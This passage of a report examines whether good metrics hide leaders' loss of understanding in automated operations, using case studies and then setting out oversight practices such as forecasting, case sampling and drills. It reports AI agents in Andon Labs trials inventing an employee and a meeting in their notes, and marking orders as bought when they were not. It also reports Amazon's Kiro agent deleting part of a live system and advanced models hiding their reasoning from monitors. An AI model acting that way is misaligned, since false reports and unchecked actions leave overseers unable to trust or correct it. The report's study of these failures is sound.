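4. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth server the switch turned on Power Peg. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

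Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop any orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from.

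Staff could see the trades but could not explain them, so one of their attempts to fix the problem increased the losses. They naturally suspected the new code, which had just gone into use, and removed it from the seven servers that were working. This allowed Power Peg to run on those servers too.

Knight fits the claim only partly, because no live metric looked good while the firm was losing money. Its compliance record had looked good, however. The compliance department had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight satisfied the SEC's rule on market access. The chief executive signed a certification in March 2012. Nobody in that review had considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Years of normal trading had not exposed the fault either, because Power Peg was never switched on during that time. Knight resembled a firm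 that forecasts accurately for everything it tries but is wrong about something it has not tried.

An earlier accident could have prompted a wider review. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and the SEC criticized this response as too narrow. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

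### Zillow's growth in home purchases

The US property website Zillow started a business called Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy, renovate and resell homes. Zillow's chief executive, Richard Barton, wanted it to trade 5,000 homes a month by 2024. Much of what outsiders know about its decisions comes from an investor lawsuit, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* In 2022, a federal court in Washington State summarized the investors' allegations and let most of the case go ahead. The court had to assume at that stage that the factual allegations were true, so its summary is not a finding that they are.

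Zillow made more profit per home in the second quarter of 2021 than it had planned. Jeremy Wacksman, then chief operating officer, told a conference that September that the company aimed to stay within 2% of break-even on each home but had made 5.76%. He attributed a good part of this to rising house prices but said that some of the improvement would last.

According to the investors, Zillow was also missing its targets for buying homes and had decided that its model underestimated how fast prices were rising. It responded with "Project Ketchup", which raised offers above the levels suggested by the algorithm and by Zillow's pricing analysts. The investors allege that the increases averaged between 4% and 8% from about June to August 2021.

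On a $400,000 home, an increase of that size adds $16,000 to $32,000 to the price. A margin of 5.76% on the same home is about $23,000, so an increase in the middle of the range would use up the margin unless house prices kept rising. This would not appear in the profit figures for some time, because Zillow recorded a profit or loss on a home only after the sale. The effect appeared much sooner in the purchase figures. Zillow's quarterly results show that it bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032.

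On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business. It reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Barton said that house prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

At Zillow, a fast measure clearly improved while a slow one deteriorated, but it is less clear that the leaders lost understanding. They evidently did not know where house prices were heading. If the investors are right, however, executives knew they were paying more than the algorithm recommended and concealed this from shareholders. Zillow's lawyers have argued that its trouble with pricing was already public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow's Appeal of Investor Class Status Stumbles Before Court*. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

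The Zillow case is also weaker evidence about automation than it first appears. According to the investors, people at the company overrode the algorithm to meet a target and paid more for homes than it recommended.

### Klarna's average satisfaction score

In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant for customer service had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with its human agents, and expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year.

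In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept its AI assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 in early 2024.

An AI can match human agents' satisfaction score while giving worse service if it gets easier cases. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple queries and 70% of those with hard ones, and two-thirds of queries are simple. Their average is about 83%. An assistant that handles only simple queries and satisfies 83% of those customers matches that average, but does seven points worse than people did on the same kind of query. Klarna's announcement did not break down satisfaction by difficulty, so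 outsiders can't tell whether this happened there.

It is also unclear whether Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, discovered the decline in quality late, which would fit the claim that good metrics can hide a loss of understanding, or knew about it and accepted it for a while to save money. The fall in repeat inquiries is a reason not to dismiss the early results, since customers whose problems remain unsolved tend to come back.

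### Amazon's dispute over AI-linked outages

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. Engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system, and the agent had deleted and recreated part of it. The disruption affected a tool that customers in part of China used to track their spending. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer involved had broader access than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual changes. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

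In March, the newspaper reported that Amazon's retail business called a meeting about a series of outages, and that a briefing note mentioned AI-assisted changes. One outage disrupted the shopping site for about six hours. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. It said that in that one incident, an engineer followed incorrect advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal document. Business Insider reported that Amazon temporarily required two people to review changes to its most important systems.

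Customers notice an outage immediately, so these incidents don't show a good metric hiding a problem for months. The closest example is an internal target, described by the Financial Times, for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Developers could meet it without understanding the changes the tools made. There is no public evidence that the target caused any of the outages.

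Amazon's explanations still describe gaps in understanding. In one case, people did not realize how much access an agent would have. In the other, an engineer did not know the advice was based on an outdated document. It may be fair to call the first incident user error, but that doesn't mean the user understood the agent.

### Profits and mistakes at Andon's vending machines

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine simulation, also puts agents in charge of real businesses. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, is titled *Andon Labs* and describes its aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The company therefore has an interest in showing that agents can manage without people. It is open about their failures, but these also bring it publicity.

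In 2025, Andon and Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. *Project Vend* reports that Claudius did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The shop lost money, so its main metric showed that it was doing badly, and the case is not an example of good metrics hiding a loss of understanding.

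The agent's reports were less reliable than its balance. It described a conversation about restocking with an Andon employee named Sarah, who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security team explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. People found these errors because they knew who worked at Andon and that an AI model can't deliver orders in person. Anyone who relied on the notes would have had a tidy but false explanation of the episode. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand what had triggered the episode.

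The second phase comes closer to showing that good metrics can hide a loss of understanding. Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as its chief executive. Anthropic reported in a follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), that weeks with losses largely disappeared.

The second agent, an AI chief executive called Cash, was introduced partly to stop Claudius from giving so many discounts. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price of a sale. For example, if a shop went from 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 a month to 20 discounts and 30 refunds, its monthly cost would rise from $300 to $340, but a manager watching only discounts would think the problem was almost solved. Anthropic concluded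 that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. It also noted that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

The agents continued to make mistakes that the profit figures did not reflect. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, both agents were ready to agree to a contract for 400 pounds. Cash canceled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After one employee made an unsupported claim about a vote, Claudius announced that another had been elected chief executive of the business.

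It also helped the agent's results that Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pressing it for discounts. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), when reporters at the Wall Street Journal got a machine of their own, they persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock. The reporters tested both the old and the new setup, so this was not purely a test of the improved one, but it still illustrates how much an agent's record can depend on who its customers are.

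Profits therefore improved while the agents kept making serious errors. The case provides no evidence that the people in charge understood the business less over time. They could read the agents' conversations, and dozens of curious colleagues were trying to find faults. An ordinary vending company would have to pay for both advantages.

A later trial showed an even clearer gap between an agent's notes and the facts. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon agent to buy supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they had not been. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time. A manager who checked either the notes or the final delivery would have found nothing wrong. Only someone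 who compared the notes with the purchases before that night could have seen the problem.

### A shop and a café with agents in charge

Andon opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit. In September, SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, a loss of about $8,000 a month. Screens in the shop displayed its sales to the dollar, so it was easy to see that business was poor.

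Luna's own descriptions were more cheerful. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in a post, *On Running a Real Business*, that revenue was growing, which is easy to achieve in a shop's first two weeks. When Sherwood News asked how the shop made money, Luna answered that its margin covered rent and operating costs, and hopefully a profit. That was wrong if Luna meant the actual results, but it may have been describing the business plan. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, a store employee said that the shop's backers would pay for rent and operations for three years. The employee also said that the shop wasn't pushing sales, so its losses are a poor measure of how well an agent could run a shop under commercial pressure.

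Luna's most revealing error was losing track of an attendance policy it had written for the staff. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but took no contractual action. Andon eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

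An auditor who asked whether the shop had an attendance policy would have received a correct and reassuring answer. Finding the failure required comparing the policy, the shifts and what Luna had done. News reports that an AI had fired someone were also misleading about who was managing whom, since Andon's staff had started the process.

The shop's employees make up for Luna's other errors. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". The clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving customers unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked for it to be removed. If a new clerk followed every instruction, the shop might do worse even though the agent had not changed. The owners could not predict this from sales figures, because these reflect both the agent's decisions and the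 clerk's judgment about which ones to ignore.

Andon's café in Stockholm, which opened the same month, depended on its staff in a similar way. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account that the baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Anyone who walked in could see errors there that would have been hidden in the total cost of supplies. The café took more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

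Andon also publishes the results of small online businesses that agents invent and run. Eight of those on its page *Make Me a Million-Bench* had made a combined 11 sales and lost $1,142. Like the shop and the café, these businesses aren't examples of good metrics hiding a loss of understanding, because their metrics are bad. They suggest that agents can't be relied on to produce good metrics when they run a business.

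### Approving agents' work without reading it

At a conference in Macau on 2 December 2026, Xiankun Wu, founder of the start-up Kuse, said he had delegated many tasks to AI agents and grown tired of reviewing their output, so he would just press "OK". Ganglani (2026), in *'I thought I was in control'*, reports that when the company had an AI write notes on its employees, the AI called Wu the company's bottleneck.

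Wu did not name a metric that had looked good or a mistake that had got through, or say how long it took to change his habits. But the habit could easily produce good figures, just as less attentive engineers would raise the apparent success rate of Anthropic's coding sessions. If a manager approves everything unread, the approval rate rises to 100% and the average review time falls to a few seconds. A company therefore can't show that people supervise its agents just by counting human approvals.

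Kuse sells an AI worker called Junior, which more than 200 companies use. A founder who sells such a product has little reason to invent a story about losing control of it, so the admission is somewhat more believable. But the story also advertises how much work the agents can produce, and it makes a good conference anecdote. It is one experienced user's account and doesn't show how common the experience is.

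### How far to trust case reports

Journalists and regulators are much more likely to write about an automated operation that fails than one that works. If 10 of 1,000 such operations failed badly, and the press covered 8 of those failures and 10 of the other 990 operations, failures would make up 44% of published cases but only 1% of operations. Published cases also leave out companies whose leaders have lost understanding but have not yet had a failure, and the claim is mainly about these companies. Overrepresenting failures makes the problem look more common than it is, while leaving out these companies makes it look less common, so counting cases can't establish how common it is.

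Publicity also affects which cases become known in other ways. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, dismisses the San Francisco shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon, and admits that covering it helps the company. Collections of incidents can also mislead. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes the Stockholm café in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (OECD, 2026) has an AI-generated summary stating that no direct harm had occurred, but the explanation beneath it refers to violations of labor rights. Petersson told Fortune that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities. Simply counting the monitor's entries would treat this café the same as a case in which people were hurt.

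None of these companies published a test of what its leaders could explain, predict or correct before and after automation. Knight's staff may have lost the relevant knowledge in the nine years after the firm stopped using Power Peg, or the people on duty in 2012 may never have had it. At Klarna and Zillow, leaders may have understood the risks and taken them anyway. It is much easier for outsiders to see that a decision turned out badly than to find out what the people who made it knew.

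Hindsight also makes warnings look more obvious than they were. Readers now know that the 97 emails at Knight mattered, but its staff did not usually read messages of that kind. Suppose that such a batch of emails arrived every trading day and warned of a disaster once in ten years, or about once in 2,500 batches. If reading the emails would have prevented a loss of $460 million, it was worth about $184,000 per batch, far more than an employee's time would cost. Ignoring them was therefore a mistake even without hindsight, provided that someone knew what was at stake. But it was hard to know in advance which of the firm's many automated messages deserved that attention.

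## Practices that keep leaders able to explain and correct results

Most of the practices that could preserve understanding are older than AI agents. Nobody appears to have tested them on the leaders of AI-run operations, so the evidence comes from other settings. In the table, "tested" means an experiment found a benefit from the practice or its main component. "Used elsewhere" means organizations rely on the practice without such evidence. The hours are rough guesses for the invented refund desk, which handles 10,000 cases a month.

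| Practice | Loss it mainly addresses | Staff hours a month | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing written forecasts and surprises | Never learning how the new system works | 12 | Tested on students and soldiers |
| Reading randomly chosen cases | Fading skill at judging cases | 10 | Used elsewhere |
| Explaining a change before approving it | Never learning how the new system works | 4 | Main ingredient tested; the approval rule is only proposed |
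| Drills with agents off or faults inserted | Fading skill at finding and repairing faults | 5 | Partly tested on pilots; used by software companies |
| Recording why people made decisions | Missing reasons | 1 | Tested on students |
| Challenge by independent experts | Wrong assumptions that insiders share | 5 | Used in banks and AI laboratories |

These practices take 37 hours a month in total, about a quarter of one full-time job. If staff used to spend six minutes on each case, the agents save 1,000 hours a month, and the practices use less than 4% of the time saved.

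### Forecasts and surprises

At the end of each month, the head of the refund desk forecasts about five of the next month's figures. Each forecast is a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, with a reason for it. Colleagues make their own forecasts before seeing anyone else's or the agents'. A month later they compare the forecasts with the results and investigate the biggest misses, whether the results were better or worse than forecast.

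The forecasts have to be in writing because people misremember what they expected. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, if students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A manager relying on memory could easily think that a surprising month went roughly as expected.

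The best evidence for reviewing successes as well as failures comes from soldiers practicing navigation. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, found that soldiers who discussed both after each day's training improved more than those who discussed only failures. The benefit may be smaller on a refund desk, because a bad refund policy can go unnoticed for months, while a lost soldier finds out within hours.

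Five forecasts a month make 60 a year, and about 12 of them should miss. If the forecasts are independent, someone whose ranges are right 80% of the time would miss 20 or more in only about 1% of years, so a head who misses that many probably understands the desk less well than they think. A good score is harder to interpret, because a head can earn one by extending last month's trend. At least one forecast should therefore concern something new, such as a changed refund limit or a small trial of an option that the agents rank lower.

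### Reading randomly chosen cases

Each month, software picks 100 cases at random. A reader looks at the customer's messages and photographs, decides what the desk should have done, and only then looks at what the agent did. Readers who see the agent's decision first may just approve it.

A monthly sample of 100 cases will usually include a fault that affects 1 case in 50. For a fault that affects 1 in 1,000, the chance is under 10% in a month and about 70% over a year. The company can improve these odds by choosing half the sample from large refunds, new customers and other groups where a mistake would be expensive. The other half should stay random, because only that half can reveal problems nobody thought to look for.

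A reader may miss a bad case even when it is in the sample. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by having software occasionally add a weapon to the X-ray image of a harmless bag. A refund desk could mix ten invented bad cases into the sample to keep readers alert and measure how many they catch.

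Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish reviewers who miss a mistake because they are fallible from those who lack the understanding to recognize that kind of mistake. Another review helps only in the first case. A desk whose readers can't tell torn cotton from a fake should therefore ask someone from the warehouse to read with them.

### Explaining a change before approving it

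Software practitioners have proposed "comprehension gates", which require people to show that they understand AI-written code before they add it to a product. According to one source that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, the person responsible should be able to explain what the code normally does, how it could fail and why the team chose this approach. Another source describes an agent that quizzes developers about new code and blocks it until they can explain it.

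On a refund desk, the gate would apply to changes in the agents' rules, models or permissions. The person who wants the change explains it in half a page, and a colleague asks at least one question that the explanation doesn't cover. This takes half an hour per change, which is practical for eight changes a month but not for 10,000 refunds.

Good evidence shows that trying to explain something exposes gaps in understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after they had to write out how the devices worked. The chess players whose explanations reached their boss also kept their judgment sound. But no experiment has tested whether a comprehension gate, which requires a person to give an explanation, reduces failures, and a person can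 pass a carelessly designed gate by pasting in an explanation the agent wrote.

Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve decisions the system has already made provides only a "veneer" of human oversight. A company can test whether approval has become a formality by occasionally submitting a deliberately flawed change.

### Drills with the agents off or a fault inserted

A company can switch the agents off for an afternoon and have people handle the cases, or it can insert a fault and time how long people take to find it. Airlines have long used simulators for similar exercises.

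*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practiced them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. If this carries over to a refund desk, former staff would still know how to issue a refund after two years but might struggle to work out what had gone wrong. Drills should therefore test diagnosis more than routine handling.

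Drills should also come as a surprise. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall, presented either as they were in training or unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but responded more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came without warning.

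Software companies run failure exercises on their live systems. Netflix uses a program to shut down servers at random, and it also simulates the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud. Netflix reported in *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) that this practice helped it avoid significant harm during a real Amazon outage that September. This is the company's own account, with no comparison group, and the exercises mostly test whether the software can recover by itself. Google's yearly exercises, which Krishnan describes in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), come closer to testing people. They have included a simulated disaster at headquarters, which forces staff elsewhere to manage without the colleagues they would normally ask.

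A drill on the refund desk could go as follows:

1. Someone outside the desk changes a rule so that agents accept damage photographs without checking them. The change applies only to claims that the company submits itself, so no customer is affected.
2. Nobody tells the desk.
3. The organizer records when someone notices, finds the rule, stops it and lists the claims to correct.
4. The company compares that time with the loss it could bear.

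Suppose real fraud of this kind would cost the company $2,000 a day, and the company could tolerate a loss of $20,000. The desk then has ten days to notice the fake claims. If it takes five, it passes. If nobody notices within ten days, the organizer ends the drill, and the company has learned, without paying any fake claims, that similar fraud could go unnoticed until losses reached its limit.

A few drills can't prove much, because a desk that passes all four in a year might still have a true success rate of only about 50%. The organizer should vary the faults, since people who practice the same one every quarter will learn to spot only that one.

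### Recording why people made decisions

A decision record can fit on one page. It states what the company decided, why, which alternatives it rejected, what it expected to happen and when it will reconsider. During a postal strike, a manager exempted one region from sending photographs. The exemption remained in force for a year with no known purpose, which a 60-day expiry date would have prevented.

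Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006) tested records of this kind in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*. Fifty graduate students made decisions about a software design after its requirements changed. Those who could use documented reasons for the earlier choices made better decisions and took no longer. The records in the experiment were complete and easy to find, which may not be true in a company after several years.

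The person who makes a decision should record the reason when they make it. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that an AI system asked for the reason later may invent a confident-sounding one, which is worse than answering that the reason is unknown. An agent can help by drafting the record from the discussion and reminding people when the record expires.

### Effective challenge in banks

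Long before AI agents, banks faced the problem of trusting systems that few of their managers understood. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank regulator, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It covers the mathematical models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and measure risk. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

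According to the two regulators, effective challenge depends on three things:

- **Incentives:** the challengers are separate from the people who built the model, and their pay does not suffer if they find fault.
- **Competence:** they have the technical knowledge to analyze it.
- **Influence:** they have enough authority and support from senior management for their findings to lead to action.

A refund desk could easily have reviewers who are competent, independent or able to get their findings acted on, but none who is all three. The engineer who maintains the agents is competent but would be criticizing his or her own work. An internal auditor is independent but may not know how the agents divide the cases. A consultant could be both competent and independent and still write a report that nobody acts on.

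The regulators also warned that people who use a model seldom challenge a result that favors them, and may wrongly conclude from good results that the model carries little risk. In the accompanying letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve asked banks to review every model at least once a year. It considered these reviews important in calm economic periods, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

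The principle is widely used, but it is unclear how much it helps, and it did not prevent a well-known failure at JPMorgan. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance came out, the bank's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio. A JPMorgan task force reported in 2013 that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably made the risk look lower than it was. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The task force thought that pressure for a quick approval might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The reviewers may also have lacked the influence to insist on more time.

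On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which should come from people with expertise, independence, and the standing to bring about change. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The guidance no longer sets a minimum of one review a year, and its section on using models leaves out the warning about favorable outcomes.

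More importantly for AI-run operations, the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. They leave banks to choose suitable controls for these systems. The regulators promised to ask for public comments on the subject "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary AI agents. The OCC (2026) suggests making controls stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. One of the framework's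 16 components is internal audit and independent challenge.

Morrison Foerster reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no new requirements for banks. According to the law firm's summary, the framework covers monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which would help detect failures hidden by a good average. As of early December 2026, US bank examiners have sensible questions to ask about AI agents, but this guidance does not require banks to subject those agents to effective challenge.

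### Outside examiners at AI laboratories

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

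OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay matters more when progress is fast. If a laboratory is advancing twice as fast as before, a three-month delay leaves a report as far behind as a six-month delay used to.

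These assessors have access comparable to that of bank examiners, but they work by agreement with the companies they examine rather than under legal powers. By the standards of the 2011 guidance, they are competent and fairly independent, but their influence depends largely on what they can publish. Even narrow redactions can remove important material, and METR lost most of its most informative evidence this way.

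Outside examiners help an organization's leaders by finding errors the leaders had relied on, as METR did when it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. They help less if the leaders leave the questioning to them. A company that runs a refund desk could get some of the same benefit by having the head of another department spend two days there each quarter.

### One monthly review of the refund desk

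In this invented example, the refund desk serves a shop with 100,000 orders a month. In October, refund costs fell from $2.00 to $1.80 per order, saving $20,000. The resolution rate rose by about one percentage point, and every figure met its target. At a dashboard meeting, the head of the desk would report these results, everyone would be pleased, and the meeting would move on after five minutes.

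A review designed to preserve understanding takes two hours and includes the head, the warehouse supervisor, a fraud analyst, someone from finance and the engineer who maintains the agents.

1. **Compare forecasts with results (15 minutes).** The head had forecast a cost of $1.92 to $2.08 per order. The actual figure, $1.80, is the month's largest miss, so the group discusses it first even though it is good news.
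2. **Propose explanations (20 minutes).** The warehouse supervisor says that a supplier has started packing glassware better. The fraud analyst suspects that the agents are refusing more valid claims. The engineer points out that customers abandoned 12% of the 1,700 damage claims they opened, compared with the usual 5%.
3. **Work out how much each one explains (30 minutes).** The desk paid 300 fewer glassware claims at an average of $40, which accounts for $12,000. The agents approved the same share of completed claims as before, so there is no sign of extra refusals. The 120 additional abandoned claims account for up to $4,800. The remaining $3,200 or more is within the normal monthly variation.
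4. **Read cases (30 minutes).** The five people read 50 randomly chosen abandoned claims, ten each. In 31 of them, the customer stopped replying after the agent asked for a second photograph. The decision record states that the engineer introduced this request on 3 October to catch fakes, and expected it to affect 3% of damage claims. It affected 15%.
5. **Decide (20 minutes).** The engineer thinks that most customers who gave up were sending fakes. The head thinks that most were honest and found the request annoying. They agree on a trial. In November, the agents will skip the request for a random half of the claims that would have triggered it, and the company will collect and inspect 60 of the items it refunds in that half. The head forecasts that fewer than 10% will be undamaged, and the engineer forecasts more than 30%. If fewer than 12 of the 60 are undamaged, they will drop the request.
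6. **Record the decision (5 minutes).** The engineer writes down the reasons, both forecasts and the date of the next review.

Most of the saving was real, and the group can now explain it. But the company may also have been saving money by wearing out honest customers. The dashboard counted the cases of customers who gave up as resolved, which made this look like better service.

The example is tidier than most real meetings, where causes overlap and some data are missing. It also depends on the other practices. Without the decision record, the group might not have connected the abandoned claims to a change made on 3 October.

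### Whether the agents' own explanations are enough

The head of the desk could have saved time by asking an agent why so many claims had ended without a refund. The agent might have correctly answered that the customers stopped replying, which explains each case but doesn't usefully explain the change.

An agent's account of its own decisions may also be incomplete or false. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Leaders should therefore test an agent's explanation rather than assume it is true.

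Agents are easier to test than people in one respect, because a company can give them the same case again with one detail changed. Suppose an agent's explanation for refusing a claim is that the photograph had no date. The desk copies the claim, adds a date and submits it again. If the agent still refuses, the missing date was not the whole reason. Repeating this with 20 refused claims would take an hour or two and give the head a rough idea of how far to rely on the agent's explanations. The desk should also resubmit some claims unchanged, because an agent's decisions can vary from one run to the next.

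A practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues similarly writes that explanations from AI are a useful starting point but no substitute for "the team deciding what it believes".

### Whether keeping people involved costs too much

In *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, a book excerpt, Cheek (2026) argues that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on involving a person in decisions a machine could have made the day before. Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, compares such companies to a car whose driver has to approve every emergency stop. In pricing, supply routes and customer support, he regards a human operator's hesitation as a bottleneck, not a safety feature.

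This is a strong argument for individual decisions. If a person spent two minutes approving each of the desk's 10,000 monthly cases, the work would take 333 hours a month, and customers who wrote at night would wait until morning. The approver would probably soon stop reading the cases. Manheim and Homewood agree that some systems run too fast for anyone to supervise in real time, and that people have to set strict limits on them in advance.

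Checking everything can stall work even when no person is waiting. Adomaitis, an AI researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a two-week trial in which a group of agents built a large software product with little human involvement. When the agents had to validate every intermediate result perfectly before moving on, they got stuck in loops. They made progress once they could continue with code that was good enough and fix it later. Adomaitis gives no figures, but the trial is a reasonable warning against a checkpoint at every step.

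The practices described here mostly avoid this drawback because people examine rule changes and a sample of past cases while the agents keep issuing refunds. Cheek also excludes from his claim decisions that need distinctly human abilities or where delegation could do real harm. He accepts that a company will at first spend more time auditing an agent than it would have spent doing the work. He calls this the "reliability tax" and expects the companies that get through it to reach "trust-based autonomy".

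A company can reasonably audit an AI agent less as it proves reliable, but it should not stop altogether. If people check 300 random cases and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but only for the agents they checked and that mix of cases. The result may no longer hold after a model update or a new kind of fraud.

Cheek's excerpt also gives no data comparing companies that keep people involved with those that don't, so the competitive cost is unknown, but a company can make a rough estimate of whether the practices are worthwhile. At $60 an hour, 37 hours a month cost about $27,000 a year, so the practices pay for themselves if they prevent one loss of $270,000 every ten years. A desk that could never lose that much should do less, perhaps reading 20 cases a month and keeping decision records. In some markets, a company that skips all of these practices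 will save money for years and never be worse off for it.

### Results that people can trust without following each step

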